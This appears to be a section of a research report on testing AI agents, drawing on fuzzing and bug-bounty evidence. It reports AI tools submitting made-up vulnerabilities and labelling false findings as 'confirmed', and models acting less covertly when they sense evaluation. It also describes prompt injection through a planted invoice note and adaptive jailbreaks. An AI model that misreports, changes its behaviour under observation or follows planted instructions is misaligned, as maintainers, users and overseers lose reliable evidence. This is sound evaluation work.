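The number of possible tool sequences is a much less useful total. An agent with ten tools has 100,000 possible sequences of five calls and ten billion of ten calls, even before counting the different inputs it can pass to each tool. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also notes that the number of possible runs grows with the length of the task. It suggests defining classes of permissible runs and sampling from those, though someone then has to decide what the classes are.

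*AgentAssay* (2026) makes the total manageable by counting simpler things. It gives an agent's tests five separate scores between 0 and 1, for tools, paths, states, boundary cases and models. The tool score, for example, is

C_tool = tools used in at least one test / tools available

so tests that use three of an agent's ten tools score 0.30. The score is easy to calculate and would immediately reveal that nobody had tested the other seven. But a tool counts as covered after a single trivial call, a limitation that the paper acknowledges and tries to offset with its boundary score.

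Simple scores can also reach their ceiling while failures remain undiscovered. *FLARE* (2026) applies coverage-guided fuzzing to systems of several cooperating agents. The tool beat ordinary fuzzers on most measures of coverage, but did not differ significantly from them on one measure of agent behaviour. The paper attributes this to the fact that many current systems consist of simple, single-task agents, so even a normal run exercises most of what the measure counts. Yet FLARE found 21 cases in which agents carried out their tasks wrongly, for instance by departing from instructions. The three ordinary fuzzers found none of these, though they did find crashes.

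Some of an agent's behaviour depends on conventional code, and engineers could measure test coverage of that code today. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines branches where the program's next step depends on the model's output. Of the 98 branches that control the overall flow of the agent's work, existing tests tried both outcomes in only 14 and neither outcome in 62. Policy checks were tested better, with both outcomes tried in 15 of 30. These figures concern developers' own tests and not probe libraries, but they suggest that testing has large gaps even where coverage can be measured.

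In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a benchmark misses without counting behaviours. They turn the benchmark's existing failures into a short list of safety rules, add the rules to an agent's instructions, and have a model generate new test cases. If the agent still acts unsafely in a new case, they treat that case as one the benchmark doesn't cover. Li and colleagues define a new failure in much the same way. *Who Tests the Testers?* estimates that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe behaviour overall, although the rate was below 20% in every environment taken from AgentHarm, one of the three benchmarks.

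The result depends heavily on the agent, however. In the same email environment, the share of new cases that remained unsafe was 56.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% with the stronger GPT-5. Some of the lower figures may also be mostly noise, since the model that judged safety was 91.5% accurate. And the share levels off as the generator produces more cases, which may only mean that the generator can no longer produce new kinds of cases. Maintainers could still use the method to find out which of two sets of probes leaves more failures unprevented on the same agent, but not to measure what percentage of an agent's possible failures their library covers.

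## How test collections go stale, and what keeps them working

A fuzz target written in 2018 calls a program's functions as they existed then. If developers later rename a function or tighten a check, the fuzz target may stop building, or it may keep running but reach less of the code. Agent probes can go stale in the same way, but fuzz targets are easier to study because OSS-Fuzz has published daily coverage reports for years.

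### Old harnesses mostly hold up

The preprint *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling et al., 2025) followed the harnesses of 433 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz from 2016 to 2024. A project's harness here means its fuzz targets and their supporting code. The study counted each change to a harness as a new version, for a total of 29,019.

Mean coverage rose by only 0.26% after the updates and median coverage didn't change, though the researchers had expected an increase. Of the updates, 92.36% changed coverage by less than 5% in either direction, 5.54% raised it by at least 5%, and 2.1% lowered it by at least that much.

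Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version under the same title, with stricter filters. It merges updates made within three days of each other and drops projects with too little data, leaving 9,609 versions from 342 projects. Updates still have almost no immediate effect on coverage, but they do help to find bugs. The number of bugs per changed line of code rises in the week after an update, a benefit that coverage alone would not show.

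The revised study also reports that projects with more frequent updates find more bugs, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both rates are divided by the number of changed lines, which can produce a correlation by itself.

Harnesses that nobody updated kept working surprisingly well. Their average coverage fell only slightly, and about 5% of them lost more than 5% of coverage within six months. After an initial burst of bug discoveries, they kept finding bugs at a fairly steady rate per changed line.

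These results apply only to harnesses that still built, because Görz and colleagues left out those that had broken completely. Of the daily coverage reports, 18% were missing, mostly because of broken builds. The sample may also be biased because a harness version leaves it once someone updates that version. If maintainers tend to update the harnesses that are doing badly, the old ones that remain work better than average. OSS-Fuzz also favours mature programs, which change less than agents do.

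Coverage did matter for finding bugs. In the preprint, projects with less than 35% coverage found one bug for every 14,474 changed lines, while those with more found one for every 3,985. In the revised version, the bug rate rises with coverage up to about 50%, after which the results are mixed.

### Why coverage falls

Görz and colleagues examined 322 cases by hand, most of them lasting drops in coverage of at least 5%.

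| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Errors in measuring coverage, with a tiny or suddenly smaller corpus | 158 |
| The project's own code grew or changed | 71 |
| The coverage report included code from outside the project | 47 |
| Some fuzz targets no longer built | 27 |
| Other or unclear | 19 |

In the largest group, the coverage measurement ran out of time or memory, but OSS-Fuzz recorded it as a success. This has little to do with ageing. One fuzz target for Sudo, a tool that grants administrator rights, went from about 12,000 stored inputs to 21 overnight.

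In 23 of the 71 cases of changed code, nothing had gone wrong. The compiler had stopped leaving out unused code, so the total grew and the percentage fell. In another 12, someone had made the harness worse while updating it.

Partial failures are easy to miss. Fuzzing of the download tool curl was ineffective for about a year, from the end of 2022 to early 2024, because the encryption library OpenSSL no longer built in curl's test setup. Some of curl's fuzz targets still worked, so the build as a whole didn't fail and nobody noticed.

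The closest parallel to agents is probably open62541, a library for industrial communication. Its developers made the program stop early after a certain type of message. In many stored inputs, the interesting part came after such a message, so the program no longer reached it. Likewise, if an agent starts asking a clarifying question at the beginning of every task, many stored probes will end before the agent has read the planted document.

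Görz and colleagues added warnings to OSS-Fuzz's monitoring tools for fuzz targets that disappear, measurements that fail, and coverage that falls more than 5% below its 30-day high. By the end of July 2025, there were warnings on 105 of 1,957 fuzz targets. Vanished targets accounted for 37 of the warnings and falling coverage for 13. Maintainers still have to visit a web page to see the warnings.

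### Steady coverage can still be poor coverage

In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops and had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers and about 19% code coverage, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

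This is compatible with the good record of old harnesses, because Görz and colleagues compared each harness with its own starting point. One that began at 19% and stayed there would count as perfectly stable. GStreamer's problem was that nobody had written tests for most of the program.

GitHub partly blames false confidence. Developers enrol a project, feel that Google is now protecting it, and stop checking, even when the build fails and no fuzzing happens. A badge showing that an agent has passed a well-known probe library could easily have the same effect.

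Higher coverage doesn't rule out large gaps either. The PDF library Poppler had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. But the document viewer that uses Poppler also ships with DjVuLibre, a library for another format, which the OSS-Fuzz build didn't include. DjVuLibre had a critical vulnerability that let an attacker take over a computer when the user opened a malicious file. The equivalent gap for an agent would be an add-on that every user has but no probe tests.

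### Pruning the corpus

A fuzzer keeps adding inputs to its corpus, and many of them do the same thing. ClusterFuzz therefore runs a task called corpus pruning, which Google's *Glossary* defines as removing unnecessary inputs while keeping the same code coverage. For the Chrome browser's fuzz targets this happens once a day, according to Chromium's *libFuzzer and ClusterFuzz Integration*. In outline, pruning works as follows:

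1. The pruner runs every stored input on the program and records which parts of the code each one reaches.
2. It looks for a small set of inputs that together reach everything the full corpus reached.
3. It deletes the rest, and the fuzzer continues from the smaller corpus.

If one input reaches functions A, B and C and another reaches C and D, a third that reaches only B and C adds no coverage and can be removed.

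Pruning can remove almost all of a test collection. In *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (2021), Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues examined the corpus for Suricata, a program that monitors networks for attacks. Half of the corpus's 62,726 files were exact copies of others, and pruning by code coverage left 145.

They also used more than 33 years of processor time to test whether a smaller corpus finds more bugs. They ran two fuzzers on a range of programs, starting from an empty file, a large collection of files, a pruned version of that collection, or the benchmark's own corpus if it had one. They repeated each experiment 30 times, with each run lasting 18 hours, because luck affects individual runs so much.

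Pruned collections generally did better than the full collection or the empty file. For the image encoder guetzli, the full collection was too large to get through. It had 120,000 pictures, and the two fuzzers processed less than one input per second, so neither finished a first pass in 18 hours. The pruned collections had between 13 and 463 pictures, and every one of them led to the bug that the fuzzers missed with the full collection. The choice of pruning tool made no significant difference to the bugs found.

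Starting from an empty file was the fastest way, or tied for the fastest, to find 21 of the 41 bugs it led to, but it missed bugs more often than any other starting point. Herrera and colleagues suggest an extra run from an empty file to find shallow bugs, though not for industrial-scale fuzzing.

Pruning can lose useful information, a drawback Herrera and colleagues compare to lossy compression. Two inputs can run the same code and still put the program in different states. GitHub gives the example of a web server that divides by zero only when one field has the value 4,312. An input with 4,311 in that field is very close to triggering the bug, but a pruner that looks only at coverage would treat it like any other.

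It also matters which fuzzer measures coverage during pruning. Outsiders contribute to the shared corpus of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software. In 2024 dergoegge warned in *Minimize fuzz corpora with all fuzz engines used for fuzzing* that pruning with one fuzzer loses coverage for the others, because they measure it differently. In *Delete nonreduced fuzz inputs* (2025), contributors cut the corpus from 6.2 to 2.9 gigabytes by deleting about 145,000 files, but kept reduced sets for more than one fuzzer.

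Maintainers could prune a probe library by keeping only one probe from each group that leads to the same sequence of tool calls. But if they compared the probes on a single agent, they might delete some that work only on other agents.

### Grouping crashes that share a cause

Thousands of crashing inputs may come from one bug. ClusterFuzz groups them using the stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when the program crashed, with the most recent first:

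1. It takes the stack trace and skips most of the entries that belong to standard machinery.
2. It builds a signature, called the crash state, from the top three remaining entries.
3. If an existing report has the same signature, it treats the crash as a duplicate.
4. Otherwise it files a new report.

The signature can merge different bugs or split reports of the same one. In *Unique bugs deduplicated into the same issue* (alexcrichton, 2022), a developer reported that ClusterFuzz had merged two unrelated bugs in Wasmtime, a program for running web code outside the browser. Both crashes had produced the same generic error message, which ClusterFuzz had used in the signature. A maintainer replied that separating them would split other reports that belonged together.

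The opposite error inflates the number of bugs. *Igor*, a research tool that compares simplified records of how each crash unfolded, sorted 254,000 crashing inputs from 39 bugs into 48 groups. That is nine too many, though still good by the standards of the field. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn stack traces and error reports into lists of numbers, then grouped the lists that were close together. On more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 50 known bugs, this worked better than comparing stack traces by fixed rules.

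When several groupings look about equally good, Herter and colleagues choose the one with the fewest groups. They reason that if two bugs end up in one group, the second will probably resurface after developers fix the first. This is sensible for a fuzzer that runs continuously but riskier for a probe library, where a maintainer who closes a submission as a duplicate may never run it again.

Agents don't produce stack traces, and the nearest substitute is probably the record of their tool calls. But an unauthorised payment looks much the same in that record whether the agent obeyed a planted note or misread an ordinary invoice. A signature based on the last few actions would therefore merge these two failures, much as ClusterFuzz merged the two Wasmtime bugs, even though they need different fixes.

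### Probes that no longer test anything

The simplest way for an agent probe to go stale is for something around it to change. For example, a company renames a tool or moves the agent to a new interface, and the probe's planted document no longer reaches the agent. The agent does its ordinary task, the detector finds nothing wrong, and the probe passes. There seems to be no study of agent probes comparable to the one by Görz and colleagues, so nobody can say how many break in a typical year. They probably break more often than fuzz targets, since a library's maintainers usually don't control the agents they test and may not hear about changes in advance.

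The detector can also be at fault. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. They estimate that such faults can distort agents' measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. An empty response would also pass most safety probes, because the agent has done nothing wrong.

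Those faults were there from the start, but a detector can also become less accurate over time even if nobody changes it. For example, one that searches for stock refusal phrases may miss refusals that a newer model words differently. The field lacks a study that runs the same detectors on several generations of agents and has people check the verdicts. Without one, a change in a library's pass rate could reflect a change in the agents or in the detectors' accuracy.

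### Probes that agents have learned to pass

A probe can also run correctly, with an accurate detector, and still give a misleading pass because developers have blocked only its particular wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). For most of these defences, the original evaluations reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

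A library of fixed prompts would have given most of these defences an excellent score. The study tested defences from research papers, not patches written in response to a public probe, so it doesn't show how narrow companies' everyday repairs are. But a developer who fixes whatever a scanner reports and then reruns the same scanner is unlikely to discover that a repair is narrow.

Public probes can also end up in training data, because the people and programs that collect text for new models can copy an open library. Tests of skill show some evidence of this. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave models only the description of a software bug and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% on problems from the public benchmark SWE-bench and 53% on problems from projects outside it, which suggests that the models partly remembered the answers.

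Direct evidence for safety probes is harder to find, because it would require comparing agents trained with and without a particular library's text. A model trained on the text of an attack won't necessarily resist it, and might even become more likely to follow similar instructions if that text showed the attack working.

Deliberate training on a test is better documented. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and measured their misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits. Other kinds of training generalised much better. For example, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from the situations in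 the test.

This is a serious problem for open libraries because developers can cause it without cheating. Training an agent on the probes it failed is a natural way to improve it. The agent then starts to pass those probes, but they are no longer good evidence about the failures they were written to represent. The experiment used one company's models and a test that isn't a probe library, so the size of the effect on garak's or Promptfoo's probes is unknown.

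Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models and people both did better on agent tasks than on ordinary chats. The study used models from early 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

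Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that it does, since models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being evaluated. Those tests were designed to expose deliberate deception. It is less clear whether recognising a test also makes agents better at resisting planted instructions or avoiding accidents such as deleting a database. An agent that misreads its goal might well do so even when it knows it is being tested.

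### A fixed flaw or a learned test

When a probe that used to succeed stops succeeding, maintainers may be tempted to delete it. They should first find out why.

If developers have really fixed the flaw, the old probe is still useful because the flaw may return. In experiments by Herrera and colleagues, the benchmark put known bugs back into real programs, including three in the part of PHP that reads information stored in photographs. The corpus supplied with the benchmark contained pictures that PHP's developers had kept as tests for these bugs. The unchanged pictures triggered all three, while fuzzing from the other starting corpora never triggered two of them. Pruning the corpus by coverage alone could have removed those pictures.

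If the agent has only learned to pass this particular probe, a pass no longer supports the claim that the agent resists this kind of attack. The probe might still catch a relapse in the exact case it contains.

New variants of a test can help distinguish a general fix from training on the original test. For example, an invoice might contain a note asking the assistant to change the payee. If the payment system now rejects every payee who isn't on an approved list, rewording the note or moving it to an email won't help the attacker. If developers instead trained the assistant on that invoice, the original attack may fail every time while some of the variants succeed.

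Suppose the stored probe succeeds in none of 20 runs, and 20 fresh variants, run once each, succeed six times. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the repair probably blocks the stored probe but not many of its variants. If none of the variants succeeds either, the evidence for a real fix is better but still limited, because zero successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

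Variants don't help much if the agent recognises all of them as tests. If an invoice asks for money to go to "Test Payee 7", the agent can easily tell it's a test, however the rest of the note is worded. The variants would need plausible names, realistic amounts and an application with some history in it, which take a volunteer longer to create than a new sentence.

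## What bug bounties show about discovery, duplicates and the load on maintainers

Producing convincing variants takes people's time, and paying them is one obvious way to get more of it. Software companies have done this for years through bug bounties. Their records give some idea of what a confirmed flaw costs, how long contributors stay interested and how often they report the same flaw. More recently, the small team behind curl has described in detail how bug reports affect the people who read them.

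### What two browser makers got for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for the browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, an average of roughly $1,160. Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox, an average of roughly $3,000. Outsiders' reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories over that period, and 24% of those in Firefox's.

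Each programme cost about $190,000 a year in rewards. According to SecurityWeek, Finifter and colleagues estimated that bounties were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring full-time security researchers. Sridhar and Ng (2021) also concluded that bounties are cost-effective, using a large private dataset from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a financial interest in that conclusion.

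Rewards are only part of the cost, because staff also have to read the reports that turn out to be wrong. If each report takes half an hour to read and staff time costs $100 an hour, reading costs about $330 per real flaw when 15% of reports are confirmed. When only 5% are confirmed, it costs $1,000, nearly as much as Chrome's average reward.

Most Chrome rewards were small, with a chance of a much larger one, while Mozilla paid a fixed amount. Google got more than two and a half times as many paid reports for about the same money. This is only weak evidence that rewards should be set to include the chance of a big prize as a way to attract people cheaply, because the browsers were built differently and Firefox had far more critical flaws.

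Few people can live on this income. The most common number of rewards per person was one in both programmes. But a small group earns a large share of the rewards. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) examined data from HackerOne and Facebook and found that the 7% of participants with ten or more bugs had earned 1,622 bounties, or 39% of the total, while the other 93% had earned 2,523.

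### Why researchers move on to new programmes

It might seem to follow that a programme should concentrate on keeping its most productive people. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, argue nearly the opposite. They studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that valid reports usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch. After the peak, the number fell roughly in proportion to

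1 / t^0.4

where t is the time since launch. On this curve, a programme gets a third as many valid reports in week 16 as in week 1, and about a sixth as many in week 100. Not every programme followed the curve. Twitter's reports arrived at an almost constant rate, and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after the launch.

Maillart and colleagues explain the decline partly by what a researcher can expect to earn. They calculate the expected payoff by multiplying the chance of reaching a k-th find by the total reward for k finds. Within one programme, the total reward grows as k^1.40 but the chance shrinks as k^−1.85, so the expected payoff falls as k^−0.45. By the tenth find it is about a third of its value at the first. Across many programmes, the exponents are 1.24 and −1.05, so the expected payoff rises slowly, as k^0.19. Researchers can therefore expect to earn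 more by making a few finds in each programme and moving on. The calculation leaves out the hours researchers spend searching, for which there were no data.

New programmes seem to draw reports away from existing ones. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' regression, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month for every existing programme. The loss shrank with age, although they had expected the oldest programmes to lose the most. When they compared each programme only with itself, the estimated loss fell to zero at an age of about 16 months. Old programmes may already receive too few reports to lose many more.

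Programmes with twice as many researchers turned up about 2.1 times as many bugs, while each researcher found only a limited number. This real-world evidence supports the idea that adding a different searcher can help more than extra effort from the same one, but doesn't prove it, because programmes full of easy bugs will attract more researchers.

Maillart and colleagues advise bug bounty managers to keep recruiting newcomers and to advertise major software updates, when there are new bugs to find. They also suggest that managers could lower rewards while their staff are overloaded. A probe library could likewise advertise the release of a new agent. Its maintainers should also expect some contributors to leave when a newer library or a prize competition opens.

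### How often two people find the same flaw

A bounty normally goes to the first person who reports a flaw, so later finders do the same work without pay. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that at least two independent parties reported. Its sample included only serious flaws, except for OpenSSL, where it also included medium-severity ones.

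| Software | Flaws in the sample | Flaws reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Even these numbers were hard to get. The first version of the study overcounted, partly because many of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeated automatic reports from ClusterFuzz or several reports from one person. Correcting this and similar problems lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Other records leave duplicates out. For example, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one.

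Another reason the rates are probably too low is that hardly anyone reports a flaw again once its patch is public, which effectively ends the count. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report.

In the same year, the research organisation RAND published a much lower figure. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied information on more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. A private group had developed them between 2002 and 2016 and kept the underlying vulnerabilities secret. Outsiders found and published about 40% of these vulnerabilities over the 14 years, with 5.76% in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. Herr and colleagues' three-month figures are 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

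Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery whenever two parties reported the same flaw to the software's developer. Many of those people were searching the same popular programs with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart started from a secret collection of flaws that were useful for attacks and checked which later became public. A flaw that a foreign government had also found and kept secret would not have counted as rediscovered.

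The choice of average also matters. Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into intervals, calculated the share of flaws that outsiders published in each, and took the median. Because there were so few flaws, many short intervals contain no discoveries, which pulls the median towards zero. For 30-day intervals the median was zero, even though outsiders did publish some of the flaws.

The RAND study also gives a figure much closer to Herr and colleagues' estimates. Using the 127 exploits with good dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its vulnerability becomes public. If the risk of discovery is constant, as they assumed, about 13.5% would become public each year. The exploits with good dates may not be typical of the rest, so this figure doesn't fully reconcile the studies, but it does mean that 5.76% shouldn't be treated as the natural rate at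 which people rediscover flaws.

Herr and colleagues' figures are the better guide for a probe library, whose contributors openly search the same well-known agents. The figures probably still understate the duplicates a library would receive, because less severe flaws tend to be rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, another bounty company, told Herr and colleagues that its rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two severity levels.

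These data also allow a Good–Turing estimate. The 2,679 flaws must have received at least 3,019 reports, and 2,339 of the flaws were reported only once. Dividing 2,339 by 3,019 gives a chance of up to 77% that the next valid report shows a new flaw. This is too optimistic, because the data combine several programs over years of changes and omit the duplicates that nobody submitted after a patch. Still, these crowds were clearly nowhere near running out of serious flaws to find. Their members duplicated each other far less than in the earlier example of a mature library, where only 4% of valid submissions were new.

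Duplicates still have some use. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find, because an attacker may also find a flaw that several honest people have found. Herr and colleagues similarly suggest fixing flaws with a high chance of rediscovery before others of equal severity. Maintainers of a probe library could count duplicates for the same purpose if they can tell independent discoveries from copies of a published probe.

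### The case of curl

The bounty studies all predate AI tools that can write a plausible security report in minutes. The best record of what has changed since then comes from curl, data-transfer software with an estimated thirty billion installations and only a handful of core maintainers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described the changes in a series of blog posts, including *The pressure* (2026).

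curl started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, provided the money. By January 2026 researchers had reported 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and received over $100,000, or about $1,150 for each vulnerability. For years, more than 15% of submissions proved to be real vulnerabilities.

In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled and the confirmed rate fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed "AI slop", meaning confidently worded reports of flaws that a language model had made up, and a decline in reports that people seemed to have written themselves. He suspected that earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws. The maintainers published the worst reports and banned their senders, but more such reports kept arriving.

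curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub. The number of reports then fell substantially. GitHub's system turned out to be badly suited to the job, partly because the team couldn't publish invalid reports or label them for statistics. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying.

In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that submissions were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025 and that 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. Many others identified ordinary bugs. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, but invented vulnerabilities had practically disappeared.

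| Period | Reward | Platform | Reports | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Lower than in later years | Above 15% for most of the period |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fell substantially | Not published |
| March–April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project, with about half the release cycle left. He wrote that he might have to reduce his hours and that he was worried about his colleagues.

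Better reports made the load on maintainers worse because there were more real flaws to repair. Suppose a team receives 100 reports in some period of 2025 and 5% are real, so it repairs five vulnerabilities. In an equally long period in spring 2026, it receives 200 reports and 15.5% are real, so it repairs 31. The team reads two thirds fewer reports per real flaw but has more than six times as many flaws to repair. For each one, somebody has to write a patch, work out which versions are affected and write a public advisory.

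Duplicate reports have also changed, and Stenberg describes them as very detailed, more so than he thinks people would have managed by hand. A maintainer can dismiss a two-line duplicate almost immediately but has to read a long report carefully to see that it describes a known flaw in different terms. If many researchers run the same few AI models on the same code, they will probably also find the same flaws more often than the researchers of 2017 did. curl hasn't published a duplicate rate that would show whether this is happening.

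AI tools also labelled false findings as confirmed. Stenberg recounts in a post collected with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that someone scanned curl for the team in May with Anthropic's Mythos model. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team spent several hours checking them and accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the remaining one was an ordinary bug.

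The load kept growing through the autumn. On October 26, curl began requiring researchers to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Public reporting gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg saw no way to avoid that, so the team kept the more serious flaws private. The change still covers most reports, since over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity.

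Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes a large batch that arrived in November. OSS Scanner is an Anthropic service that checks open-source projects for vulnerabilities, much as OSS-Fuzz does with generated inputs. curl had asked to join. On November 5 it received 45 reported vulnerabilities at once, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The team's verdicts on the 45 were:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
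- 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities.
- Three were not bugs.
- One was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

In 41 of 45 cases, the scanner had therefore found something that needed fixing, but the confirmed rate was only 11%. The rate fell from 15–16% partly because the maintainers had started to reject vulnerabilities that were very unlikely to affect anybody. A library that changes its admission rules will also have trouble comparing its confirmed rates over time.

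In September, however, the same service had led to the discovery of one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which could in rare circumstances let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 87 found through the bounty in almost seven years.

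### What curl's experience can't prove

The reward, the platform and the AI tools all changed within a few months, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the shift from bad reports to good ones. Stenberg suspected that the rewards were a large part of the problem.

Reports to curl fell in February after it stopped paying for them, but people also had to find a new place to send them. When curl returned to HackerOne without offering a reward, the number of reports rose above its old level, so a project can receive many reports without paying for them. Nobody knows how many more curl would have received if it had kept paying.

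Bounty money alone can't explain the sharp rise in reports to curl. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and their reports stayed mostly flat or declined slightly over the same year. Curl may have been a more attractive target because it is famous and its code is easy to obtain, but Stenberg says the reason remains unclear.

In April 2026 he asked on Mastodon whether other projects were seeing the new wave of better reports. People from more than two dozen projects said yes, including Firefox, Django, the Linux kernel and Ruby, which had been one of the quiet projects in HackerOne's comparison. The poll was informal, and maintainers who were receiving many reports were more likely to answer. Still, so many projects with different platforms and payment policies saw the change that it probably has a common cause, most plausibly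 better AI tools.

The curl case is better evidence about capacity. The curl team spent its time rejecting false reports before 2026 and handling true ones afterwards. The backlog rule applies in both cases, so a probe library could filter out every worthless submission and still receive more good ones than its maintainers could handle.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Google also suspended its bounty for open-source software in October 2026, so a project can't count on a rich sponsor's programme running every year. curl's own bounty depended on outside money from the start. The suspension alone doesn't show whether rewards were attracting too many poor reports or Google had found a cheaper way to find the same flaws.

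Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software lists far more reported flaws than fixed ones. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

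That percentage shows the status of the reports at one moment, so it isn't a success rate. Some reports may have been very recent, and a maintainer may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Some may also have been like most of curl's 45, which needed a repair but posed no real danger. Even so, thousands of open reports are a lot of work for maintainers, most of whom didn't ask for it.

curl did much better with its own batch. By the time Stenberg wrote about the 45 reports, the team had dealt with all but eleven of the 41 real problems. It took intense work by experienced maintainers, some of whom customers pay to work on curl full time. A project with one volunteer would probably have taken far longer.

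A probe library's maintainers have to fix its broken probes, while the company behind an agent has to fix the agent. A library can therefore keep pace with new failures even if companies don't. But attackers can use every unfixed failure, and a public probe makes it easier to find.

### Bounties for agents' failures

AI companies have begun to pay for reports of failures that a traditional bounty would have excluded, such as an agent following planted instructions even though its code has no conventional bug. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers attacks in which planted text takes over a user's agent, but the harmful behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

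This rule means triage needs far fewer runs. If an attack works half the time, five runs give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once, while an attack that works one time in twenty needs 59 runs for a 95% chance. Checking whether a report meets the threshold is harder than seeing the failure once. In ten runs, an attack that truly works half the time has only a 62% chance of succeeding at least five times. Staff may therefore accept or reject reports near the threshold by luck unless they run the attacks many more times.

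The rule also excludes failures that matter. If a note planted in an invoice diverts the payment one time in five, an attacker who sends 20 of these invoices has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Accidents are even less likely to qualify. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one task out of 1,000, its failure rate is far below the 50% threshold, but a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would lose about ten files daily.

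This rule is reasonable for a company that has to decide whom to pay, but it would be a poor way to decide which failures deserve a probe. An open library pays no rewards, so it could accept rarer failures if someone is willing to pay for the repeated runs.

In October 2025, Google announced a separate reward programme for its AI products. It pays most for what Google calls rogue actions, in which an attack makes an AI product change a user's account or data. Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text don't qualify. These rules roughly separate agent failures from bad answers, and they give researchers a reason to look for failures that simple prompt collections tend to miss.

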